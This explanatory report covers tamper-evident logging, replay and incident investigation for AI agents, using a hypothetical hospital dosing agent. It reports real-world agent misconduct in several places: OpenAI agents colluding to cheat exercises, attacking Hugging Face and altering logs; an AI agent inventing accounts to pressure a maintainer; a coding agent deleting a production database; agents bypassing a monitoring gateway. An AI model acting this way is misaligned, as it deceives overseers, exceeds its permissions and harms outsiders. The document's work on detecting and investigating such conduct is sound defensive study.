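These methods expose tampering only if someone audits the log. Crosby and Wallach stress that an operator can safely change any entry that it knows nobody will ever audit. They want whoever submits an entry to pass the resulting checkpoint to an auditor at once, so that the submitter and the operator cannot later agree to undo the entry.

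Public witness services were still in testing in the first half of 2026. In April, the project site transparency.dev listed staging witnesses and said its production witness was in preparation. IPng, an independent operator, was in a similar position in June, according to its *Certificate Transparency* page, although it had tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs. A hospital does not have to wait for these services, because its auditor, its insurer or another hospital could run a witness for it.

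### What does the protection cost?

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured their recorder with each layer added in turn, using 10,000 artificial agent actions per run:

| Layers in use | Median time per entry | Time exceeded by the slowest 1% | Bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log (JSON) | 20.3 µs | 0.03 ms | 272 |
| Structured fields in a binary format | 6.0 µs | 0.01 ms | 476 |
| Plus hash chain | 48.2 µs | 0.08 ms | 477 |
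| Plus Merkle tree | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| Plus signed blockchain anchor | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 |

The full system took about 48 microseconds per entry and plain logging about 20, so the full system added roughly 27 microseconds, along with 240 bytes per entry. The paper's summary incorrectly gives the 48-microsecond total as the added time. Chaining added about 42 microseconds, but the faster binary format offset part of that. The slowest entries are those that complete a batch of 100, when the software builds the tree and signs a transaction.

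For the hospital group's 400,000 entries a day, this comes to a little over two minutes of computing time and 96 MB of storage. Nobody would notice the delay, because calls to language models took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds in Kodathala's tests, and even the fastest took about 40,000 times as long as the typical added delay.

The figures come from one laptop-class machine and artificial data. A replay of 38 real actions by a coding agent showed an increase of about 14 microseconds. Older results also suggest that speed is not an obstacle. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, including signatures. The hospital group produces fewer than five a second.

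### Is a blockchain worth the money?

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain, so no single company can easily rewrite it. Anchoring a log means writing its latest root to a blockchain. Only the root and a link to the previous root go on the blockchain, and the log entries stay with the operator.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing charge for 100 anchors on a test network and estimated the price from assumed fees. Anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At these prices, the hospital group would pay about $10 million a year on Ethereum or $3,400 on the cheaper network. It produces 100 entries every 22 seconds, so anchoring every ten minutes instead would reduce the yearly cost on the cheaper network to about $120.

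At these prices, cost is a poor reason to reject blockchains. The better question is whom the parties have to trust:

| Where the operator lodges the root | Whom an outsider has to trust | Does it expose two versions of a log? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own write-once storage | The operator | No |
| A timestamp authority | The authority | No, it could stamp both |
| Independent witnesses | Enough of the witnesses | Yes |
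| A public blockchain | The blockchain's continued operation | Yes, if the outsider knows where to look |

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a blockchain lets two organisations settle a dispute without agreeing on a neutral party beforehand. This advantage is real but limited, because an outsider still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the hospital, and somebody still has to keep the entries and hand them over. The paper compares the alternatives only in theory and did not measure any that work without a blockchain. It also accepts that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that public logs or timestamps may be better where the parties already agree on an auditor.

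A hospital and its AI provider can name two or three witnesses in their contract. This gives them most of the benefit of blockchain anchoring without variable fees or blockchain accounts to manage. Anchoring makes more sense when agents from companies with no such contract deal with each other.

### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

A log that resists changes seems to conflict with a patient's right to have data erased. The usual solution is to keep personal data out of the chain. The operator encrypts the content of an entry, stores it separately, and puts only its hash in the chain. To erase the content, the operator destroys the encryption key. The content can then no longer be read, but its hash remains in the chain, so later checks still work.

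Kodathala's gateway also deletes the encrypted content. It keeps the entry, marks it as redacted, and adds a new entry that records the erasure. An auditor can still see that the agent made a request and whether the gateway allowed it, but not what the message contained.

The method has some traps:

- Every copy of the key has to go, including those in backups.
- The software must not be able to recreate the key. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, it derives each entry's key from a master key for the batch. The operator has to destroy or replace the batch key too, which affects up to 99 other entries. A separate random key for each patient would avoid this.
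- Short entries are easy to guess. Anyone who suspects that an entry says "patient 4471, morphine, 50 mg" can hash that phrase and compare. The operator can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the content before hashing it, and erasing the number along with the key.
- Times, names and codes outside the encrypted part remain readable, and may still identify the patient.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether key destruction satisfies EU data protection law, because the answer depends partly on what the remaining data reveal. An operator could also destroy a key to get rid of an embarrassing entry, and the chain would still verify. Destroying a key should therefore require two people, and the system should block it if the entry belongs to an open incident.

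Crosby and Wallach offer another way to remove old entries. The auditor sets a rule for what the operator must keep, such as every entry from the dosing agent. The operator deletes the rest, and the attributes stored in the tree prove that no deleted entry matched the rule. In a simulation that kept only one computer's entries, they removed 98% of the log. An auditor can still use the remaining hashes to check the entries that were kept.

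### A valid log can still be incomplete

All these methods protect only entries that were recorded. If the dosing agent sends an order and nothing records it, the chain will still pass verification. Sequence numbers do not help, because they reveal a missing entry only if it had been given a number. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder does not guarantee completeness.

In October 2026, Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turned this into a proof. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent. The agent's log shows two emails, both approved. There are two possibilities:

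1. The agent sent only those two, and the claim is true.
2. The agent also sent a third email without approval and did not log it, and the claim is false.

The log is identical in both cases, so any method that reads only the log must give the same result in both. If that result is "true" or "false", it will be wrong in one of them. The only safe result is that the log is not enough to determine whether the claim is true. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints do not help, because they are also identical in both cases.

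The proof assumes that the company may leave things out of its log but never invents them, and that an outside record is accurate. The first assumption favors the company, so dropping it would make the log even less trustworthy. The second matters more in practice because outside systems also lose data.

A claim that every email was approved is easier to disprove than to support. If the approval records are complete, a single unapproved email disproves it. To support the claim, the company needs evidence that no emails are missing from the log.

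Zhao illustrates this with an invented case. An agent's signed log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway delivered four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth through a route that wasn't logged, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the account. Comparing the log with the gateway's record reveals the discrepancy but not which of these caused it.

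### The 28 false records

Zhao also cites an experiment in which a system's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs with falsified records, while an outside log exposed every falsification. In *Hearsay*, a preprint from September, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record written by the scaffolding of aider, a coding tool. They then made the scaffolding falsify the record during its runs, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and adding a sentence the model had never produced in another 14.

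This had to happen, because the software calculated the hashes after it had decided what to write. The experiment clearly demonstrates the problem, but it does not measure how often real logs are false.

One part of the outside log recorded everything that passed between the scaffolding and the model, and the other recorded which programs the scaffolding started and which files changed. A program then compared this log with the scaffolding's own record. Anything that appeared only in the outside log had been omitted from the scaffolding's record, and anything that appeared only in the scaffolding's record had been invented or changed.

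Finding 28 falsehoods that the researchers had planted themselves was the easiest test. They went on to harder ones, in which they altered one item in each record:

| Test | Falsehoods found | Genuine records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| Runs with a second company's model | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 of 115 without exceptions added later |
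| Runs with a third company's model, with all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The last row is the best evidence, because nobody could adjust the rules to fit the data. But with zero false alarms in 84 records, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. At 10,000 tasks a day, that would be about 350 false alarms daily, so a hospital should test the comparison on its own records first.

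The outside log also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding tool, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. In 19 of the 28 runs with the third company's model, SWE-agent's records lacked something the model had sent, usually for this reason. None of those records looked incomplete, so a bug can evidently damage a log as badly as deliberate tampering.

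Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues gave 115 altered records and their originals to three language models and a panel of people. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. The human panel, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

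With most agent software, the only record available is one the software wrote itself. Dai and colleagues used a language model to examine 16 agent frameworks. Thirteen kept no record that was protected against later changes, and the other three kept only an append-only log that the framework itself wrote. A second language model agreed with the first on 15 of the 16 frameworks.

### Keeping a second record

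An operator should therefore record an agent's actions outside the system that it monitors, at points the agent cannot avoid. It can then compare that record with the agent's own log. For the dosing agent, several such records may already exist:

| Record | Who writes it | What a comparison could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's log | The agent's scaffolding | The starting point |
| Calls to the language model | A logging gateway, or the model's provider | Missing or altered replies |
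| The order system | The hospital's records software | Orders that the agent did not log |
| The drug cabinet | The pharmacy's software | Doses that left without an order |

Some mismatches between these records will have legitimate causes. For example, the nurse stopped order 90355, so the drug cabinet should have no record of a dose for it. The comparison therefore needs a rule for cancelled orders.

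Some false results can be detected only by recording at more than one point. Dai and colleagues built a case in which the scaffolding changed a failed software test into a passed one before the model saw the result. The log of the model's messages therefore showed a pass. The log of programs exposed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed, because it had stored the test program's own failure code.

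The agent must also be unable to bypass the recorder. Kodathala tested the authorization gateway with two agent systems that still had their built-in tools for files, commands and the web. The models used those tools for sensitive actions and never went through the gateway. Dai and colleagues prevented this by making their recorder the only route out of the agent's network, and no outside connection succeeded in 84 runs. A hospital can get a similar effect by giving the order system's password to the gateway instead of the agent.

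Someone who knows the comparison rules may still be able to get false statements past them. Dai and colleagues gave a language model the rules and asked it to try. It never succeeded with new text, but it succeeded in all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A one-line fix then allowed each recorded sentence to count only once, and all 50 further attempts failed. However, the stricter rule wrongly flagged 2 of 21 genuine records from one tool. The tests covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes, so nobody knows how well the comparison would work for an agent that runs for days.

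In the later tests, the outside log needed 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, although the researchers' way of storing it took 2.78 times as much. The hospital group can easily store that much text.

Keeping the two records independent is harder. If the order system copies the agent's log, both will contain the same omissions. If one administrator can edit both, that person can make them agree. Dai and colleagues checked their outside log against the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and every one matched. The hospital could do the same unless it has chosen the option under which the provider stores nothing.

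## Can an incident be replayed?

An investigator with a sound log knows that the dosing agent ordered 50 mg of morphine at 10:02, but not why it did so or how often it would do so again. Replaying the event can help with both questions. People use the word for three different activities:

| Kind of replay | What it needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the recorded sequence | A complete and accurate log | What the system did, and in what order |
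| Re-running the system with recorded tool responses | The log, the same version and settings, and every response the system received from outside | Whether the system makes the same mistake again, and how often |
| Changing one factor | All of that, plus a suspected cause that someone can remove by itself | Whether the suspected cause makes the mistake more likely |

Reading the record is enough for some purposes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* treats legal evidence and reproduction as separate goals of incident reporting, and a court may only need to know what the agent did. But the record has to be accurate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agent had at some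 point run a different command from the one on record, so a replay of those transcripts would have included wrong commands.

Re-running an incident is easy for a sepsis model with fixed settings, but a language model may produce different outputs for the same request.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the dosing agent's model gives "5" a 99% chance and "50" a 1% chance. About one run in a hundred will then order ten times the right dose, even if nothing else changes.

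Engineers can repeat the random choices by saving the seed, the number from which the software generates them. Setting the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice, to zero would be a mistake here. The software would always pick the likeliest token, "5", and the error under investigation would never appear.

Outputs can vary even at temperature zero, because computers round numbers and the result of a sum can therefore depend on its order. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits:

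- (1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 both times.
- 1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010, because 1008 rounds to 1010.

Such differences are usually tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the software picks, and all the later text depends on that token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the problem is especially pronounced in models that reason at length before they answer. Its tests also show that the number and version of the processors can change the output.

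The order of the sums changes mainly because of other users' requests. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the software splits up its sums. An identical batch would give identical results, but a user cannot control how many other people are sending requests. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) traces variation in the results of a request sent alone to servers that reuse earlier calculations for prompts with the same opening, which also changes how they group the sums.

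Larger changes can happen between the incident and the replay. The provider may have replaced the model, or the hospital may have updated its dosing guideline. By Thursday, the overdosed patient's record mentions an antidote, and an agent that reads it may well order less morphine. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a re-run on live data tests something different from a re-run on saved responses.

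### A thousand runs at temperature zero

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

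A replay can produce different text but the same decision, so an investigator should compare whatever matters for the incident, such as a dose. *Replayable Financial Agents* compares the final decision, the tools used and their order separately, because a run can reach the same decision with different tools or in a different order.

The lab then rewrote the parts of the software that add up numbers, so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the new version, and 42 seconds after the lab improved one component.

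Later work has reduced the slowdown. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, cut it to about 34%. *Same Request, Different Answer* notes that they measured this with reuse of earlier calculations switched off. Under heavier, more realistic loads, the slowdown can be much larger. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the normal modes. The paper's own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps most of the fast software and fixes only the few choices that depend on the batch.

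They also found that, with SGLang's normal settings, changing only the load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

An operator can limit determinism to the requests that need it. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single such request can cut the output of a whole batch by 56%, and proposes a method that checks and corrects only the requests that need determinism. A hospital could use such a method for doses but not for ordinary letters.

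Deterministic software helps most if it was already running when the incident happened. If an investigator switches it on afterwards, it will give the same answer every time, but that may not be the answer the system gave during the incident. Even if the software was already running, the operator must keep everything else the output depends on. Xin and colleagues list the prompt, the seed, the model's code and weights, the hardware and software it runs on, and the fixed settings.

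### Recording a run and feeding it back

A hospital that cannot make its model deterministic can still save what the model and the tools returned. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe a recorder that does this in three steps:

1. While the agent works, the recorder saves the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision, along with the model version and settings.
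2. During a replay, it returns the saved outputs instead of contacting the model or the tools.
3. If the agent makes more or fewer calls than the record contains, the recorder raises an error.

Recording added about 23 microseconds per call, far too little to notice beside a model call.

If every output comes from the record, the replay tests only the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools. It cannot show whether the model would make the mistake again, or whether a repaired tool would stop it. Chawla and Koul therefore let engineers run chosen steps live. In one of their examples, an agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the customer wanted to sell about $1,000 worth. The replay reused the model's faulty request from the record but ran a new version of the trading tool, which blocked the sale.

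This worked for all six incidents they tried. However, they wrote the incidents, fixes and tests themselves, and simulated the model's outputs. The results show that the mechanism works, but not how well it works with a real model. Each recording also tests only one input, so a tool that blocks this sale might allow a slightly different one.

To find out whether the dosing agent would make its mistake again, the hospital has to run the model live and take only the tool responses from the record:

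| Step | Recorded run | New run | Replay software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the patient's record | Same request | Returns the saved record |
| 2 | Looks up morphine in the guideline | Same request | Returns the saved page |
| 3 | Orders 50 mg | Orders 5 mg | Marks the departure and stops |

The software stops at step 3 because it has no real response to an order for 5 mg. The hospital could continue with a test copy of the order system, or have another model generate a plausible response, but each further step would make the run less like the original.

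Replay tools differ in how strictly they check that a replay matches the original run. Chronicle counts the calls of each type, so it doesn't detect when two steps have swapped places. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that looks up each saved response by a hash of the whole request, so changing a single character prevents a match. *ReplayRCA* (2026) goes further. Before testing any suspected cause, it repeats every recorded action in a simulated environment and checks that each result matches the original byte for byte.

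A replay tool can return only responses that were saved. *Diviner* (2026), an account of an AI system that diagnoses faults in large computer networks, notes that a replay cannot reproduce live conditions such as delays, access checks and traffic limits. If the dosing agent went wrong because a lookup timed out, a replay that returns the saved page immediately might hide the cause.

### Changing one factor

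Suppose the investigator suspects that the agent misread "5.0 mg" in the guideline as "50 mg". The investigator can test this by running the agent many times with the original page and many times with a page that says "5 mg", keeping everything else the same. If the wrong order appears much more often with the original page, the decimal point contributed to the error.

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) recreated 96 reported incidents without access to the companies' logs. In one of these incidents, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database in July 2025. According to the incident report, this happened because development work and the live site shared a database. The researchers built one version in which the software's tests used the live database and another in which they used a temporary one. Current models wiped the live data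 in about half the runs of the first version and in none of the 15 runs of the second.

Across all the incidents, agents built on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the suspected cause was absent. This is good evidence that the suspected causes can produce the reported harm. It is weaker evidence about the original events, because the models often differed from those originally involved and Wang and colleagues had to fill in details the reports left out.

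With the full record, an investigator can instead restart the agent partway through and change a single step. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, explains why the results are easy to misread. Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, and issues the refund. If the investigator restarts the agent at the lookup, it may not issue the refund, but only because it also makes the later decision again. Shah therefore looks for the last step where rerunning the agent still changes the outcome, which here is the decision. Shah has so far tested the method only on artificial examples with a known cause.

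Restarting an agent can also change the result even when nothing is corrected. *ReplayRCA* controls for this by restarting the agent with its original action as well. If the error doesn't occur in 60 of 100 runs with the correction and 45 of 100 with the original action, the correction accounts for only about 15 of those 60.

Anthropic used this kind of replay on one of its break-ins. The log showed an internal research model recognising that its target was a real company and stopping the attack, which might suggest that the model had a reliable safeguard. But when the company restarted the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. Anthropic then changed one thing at a time:

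| Change at the restart point | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Fictitious company name or other details that looked fake | 0% |
| Neutral sentence added to the model's reasoning | 14% |
| Sentence that the target was real | 100% |
| Sentence that the internet was simulated | 0% |

The neutral sentence shows that added text can have an effect regardless of its content. The other limitation is that the model restarted in the middle of an attack and may have continued partly because it had already begun.

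In tests on blackmail and whistleblowing, *Thought Branches* (2025) found that handwritten edits to a model's reasoning usually had little effect, while alternative sentences that the model generated itself at the same point had much more. If an investigator edits a sentence by hand and sees no change, the original sentence may still have mattered.

Restarting an agent from the middle of a task also requires the model's input at that point, which may include its earlier reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave reasoning out of their recorder because it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and some providers may forbid customers to log it. Their log could show what an agent did, but might not be enough to restart it mid-task.

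### How many runs are enough?

When exact replay fails, the investigator can run the system many times and count. If a mistake appears in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is:

*chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

For a mistake that appears in 1% of runs, 299 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it.

| How often the mistake appears | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Runs for a 99% chance |
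|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Testing a suspected cause takes more runs than seeing the mistake once. With 300 runs of each version, a 1% mistake would appear about three times with the original guideline. If it never appeared with the changed guideline, the result would be three to nothing, which would happen by chance about 12% of the time even if the change made no difference. A five-to-nothing result would meet the usual 5% threshold, but the investigator would need about 500 runs of each version to expect five mistakes with the original guideline.

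Replaying a long task many times takes a lot of running time. Even the shortest of Anthropic's break-ins took about 10 hours, so 299 complete repeats would take about 3,000 hours. Restarting shortly before the critical step takes much less time, but it cannot be used to estimate how often an agent would reach that step.

Failing to reproduce a mistake does not show that it did not happen, because the mistake may be rare. Wang and colleagues calculate that after 15 runs without harm, the true rate could still be about 20%, and after 30 runs about 11%. The hospital group handles 10,000 tasks a day, so a mistake in one task out of 10,000 would happen about once a day, but an engineer would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. More runs will not help if the replay lacks whatever caused the mistake, such as an old guideline page that nobody saved.

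An agent can also reproduce an event that never took place. Wang and colleagues mention a headline claiming that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. An agent might well delete the files in a reconstruction, but that would not show who deleted the originals. Order 90355 in the hospital's own system is the evidence that the morphine order was real, whatever happens in the re-runs.

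### Obstacles to a replay

The version of the model that caused the incident may no longer exist. *NovaFabric* (2026), the documentation for another agent recorder, points out that providers can change a model's weights, or send requests to a different model, without notice. A hospital should therefore use a fixed version where the provider offers one, rather than a name that always refers to the newest version.

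If the weights are public, the hospital can keep a copy and its hash. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which would cost about $2.80 a month at the storage price used earlier. The hospital also needs to keep the software and have access to similar hardware. Shah found that a local model with a fixed seed replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time.

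With most commercial models, only the vendor has the weights, so the hospital has to ask the company under investigation to run the replay. The contract should say how long the vendor must keep each version after retiring it. Six months would be too short, for the same reason it is too short for logs. The contract should also let an outside investigator choose the inputs and see all the results.

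A replay must also not repeat the harm. The dosing agent should work with a test copy of the order system, without passwords for the real one and without a route to the internet. Instructions are not enough to ensure this isolation. In all four of Anthropic's break-ins, the prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left the access open. Somebody should check the isolation before starting hundreds of runs of an agent that has already caused an incident.

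Finally, a model may notice that the replay is not real. It might then behave better because it suspects a test, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. When Anthropic rebuilt a break-in as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake, so the result does not show what it would have done if it had believed the victims were real.

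A replay should be more convincing with real saved responses than with invented ones, and investigators can check the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion. That check may become less useful, because *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening.

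## How are incidents investigated?

An investigation has to establish what happened, why, and what must change to prevent a repeat. Good logs show much of what happened, and replays can help explain why. Investigators still have to decide which records to trust and which explanations to test. The organisation that knows the system best often has the most to lose from the findings.

### From frozen evidence to a working fix

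Suppose the hospital starts its review on Monday afternoon, a few hours after it switched off the dosing tool. The team first preserves the evidence by stopping the automatic deletion of logs, copying them to storage that the tool's engineers cannot change, and sending a hash of the copy to an outsider. It also keeps everything needed for a replay, including release 4.2.1 and the guideline pages that the agent read. The nurses' memories are evidence too, so the team interviews each nurse separately before showing anyone the log.

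The team then merges all the records into a timeline, with a source for every line. If the agent's log shows the order at 10:02 and the order system shows it at 10:04, either a clock was wrong or the order waited in a queue. The timeline should also show gaps, because half an hour without entries may mean that nothing happened or that the recorder failed.

The investigation team should record facts and inferences in separate columns. The team can record as fact that the agent sent "50 mg" if the agent's log and an independent record of the call agree. Explanations, such as that the agent misread a decimal point or that nurses had come to trust the tool too much, are inferences. For each inference, the team writes down what evidence would count against it. The team can test the misreading with a replay that uses a changed guideline page, but some causes can be tested without a replay. For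 example, if another ward still used the previous release and had no wrong doses, the update probably introduced the fault.

Every fix needs an owner, a deadline and a test that the team agrees on in advance. Fixes that don't depend on people paying attention are usually better, so a dose limit in the order system is better than an email asking nurses to be careful. But the limit can also cause harm, because some cancer patients need doses that would be dangerous for other people.

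The last step is to check that the fix worked. If release 4.2.1 made 1,500 recommendations, the 30 wrong ones were 2% of the total. A repaired tool that still erred at that rate would have only about a 5% chance of making 149 correct recommendations in a row. Such a run is therefore good evidence that the fix reduced errors, but it doesn't show that the fix eliminated them, because a tool with half the original error rate would have about a 22% chance of the same run.

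### Fault trees

A fault tree works backwards from the harm. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s for a US missile programme. At each level, the analyst asks what could have caused the event above, and whether several things had to happen together or any one was enough. A small tree for the overdose might look like this:

- A patient gets 50 mg of morphine. Both of these must happen:
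  - The system contains an order for 50 mg. Any one of these is enough:
    - The agent misreads the guideline.
    - The guideline is wrong.
    - The order tool changes the dose.
  - The check fails. Either of these is enough:
    - The nurse does not notice the error.
    - The software never asks for a check.

Three possible faults in the order and two in the check give six pairs of faults that lead to an overdose. Engineers call each pair a minimal cut set because removing either fault stops that pair from causing an overdose. A cut set with a single fault deserves attention first because no other safeguard would stop that fault from causing harm.

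The tree also allows a rough calculation of the overdose rate. The tool's orders were wrong 2% of the time, and staff failed to stop six of the 30 wrong orders, or 20%. Multiplying the two gives 0.4%, which matches the six overdoses in 1,500 recommendations. An infusion pump with a dose limit that misses one overdose in ten would reduce the rate to 0.04%, unless it takes its limits from the same faulty guideline.

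A fault tree includes only the causes that somebody thought to include. It works well for the checks around an AI system, but less well for the system itself. It treats "the agent misreads the guideline" as a basic component failure, like a broken valve, although no part of the software has broken.

### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues offer a way to look further into that branch. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three categories:

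- **System factors** are choices in design and development, such as weak filtering of the text that an agent receives.
- **Contextual factors** come from the agent's surroundings, such as the tools it can use or a web page with malicious instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures in functions such as understanding information and making decisions.

Cognitive errors are the most immediate causes of an incident, but they arise from system and contextual factors. If investigators conclude only that the agent misunderstood its task, they have found nothing to fix, as when a plane crash is blamed on pilot error. If they find that a web page hijacked the agent, the developer can improve the filter and the deployer can block the site, and both measures may be worth taking. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that system and contextual factors can be hard to tell apart.

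The framework needs evidence that outsiders seldom have. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, used only public reports. They could usually identify a system's purpose, and often its technology, but had to rely on expert judgement for the technical cause, so they labelled causes as "likely" or "potential". Investigators had much better records in the three cases below, though each set was incomplete.

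### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a set of security exercises. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outsiders from AI safety organisations investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. The three investigators (Wijk and colleagues) worked in OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

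Three investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, and OpenAI arranged conversations with staff. The investigators could not read that much text in six days, so they used language models for much of the analysis. A reader's summary of the full report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, puts the cost of this at about $400,000 at list prices, which OpenAI covered.

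The transcripts supported a detailed timeline. On 8 July, an agent set up the board after deciding that its task had no legitimate solution. Within about four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked across the exercises. They then worried, mistakenly, that the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated, and spent days trying to make their results look honest. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The reason agents most often wrote down for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

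The agents also tried to tamper with the evidence. They changed some logs, but the transcripts came from a different source, and the investigators saw no successful change to it. The disguised commands in the transcripts all looked like simple tests of the technique. The account of who did what that week is therefore fairly reliable, though a more skilful forgery would have been harder to spot.

The evidence about causes is much weaker. An internal research model did most of the damage, and OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented the investigators from querying it or rerunning it with one factor changed. They had to infer why the agents acted as they did from what the agents had written. The exercises themselves are a plausible cause. According to the same online discussion, the full report estimates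 that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, and impossible tasks are known to encourage cheating. Rerunning the exercises without the impossible tasks could test this, if OpenAI gave someone supervised access to the model.

Another problem was that the investigators relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, though it had carried out roughly 5% of the activity itself. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and the AI-written account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first had been too harsh. The investigators saw no outright lies and had no specific evidence that the models were protecting the agents, but a model from another company would have been a better choice for at least a second reading.

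OpenAI also limited the inquiry to 7 to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised boards in training since May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. OpenAI excluded from the inquiry how far the intruders got, whether its safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

OpenAI dealt with some of this in its own report, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes as a 37-page account running from before the attack to the days after it. It was published on the same day as the outsiders' 91-page report. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company investigated why its safeguards failed and had the security firm CrowdStrike help validate the key findings. Wijk and colleagues had not seen this report before publication and did not check its claims. The public therefore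 has to rely on OpenAI and a firm it engaged to learn why nobody stopped the agents, which is the question that matters most to the next victim.

### The UK institute's test

On 28 July 2026, a security monitor at the UK's AI Security Institute flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff found that an AI agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. The institute's *Incident Report* describes how they then searched all 122 runs of the exercise, which covered seven models. In ten runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

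In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several people and used their accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The rate of nine in 43 runs (21%) is a poor estimate of how often the model would do such things, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same exercise, and later agents used them.

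The institute published enough about its own part to fill in the framework of Ezell and colleagues:

| Category | What contributed | How strong is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training that may favour finishing a task over respecting its limits | Weak, because the institute lacked details of the training |
| Contextual factors | Open internet access, disabled safety filters, and no instruction to leave outsiders alone | Strong, because the institute chose these settings |
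| Contextual factors | A faulty prompt that made the task look unsolvable within its limits | Mixed, because the agent also misbehaved in some runs that had the right instructions |
| Cognitive errors | Misreading signs that the maintainer was a real person, and going ahead regardless | Fairly strong, from the transcripts and later experiments |

The categories can overlap. The safety filters, for example, are part of Anthropic's system, but the institute switched them off for the test. The table also suggests who has to act. The institute can change the context, and has promised tighter network controls and checks that each task is solvable, but only Anthropic can change the training. The framework is less useful for explaining why the behaviour went on for three days before anyone noticed. The institute blamed the delay on general security monitoring that it had not designed to watch tests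 as they ran.

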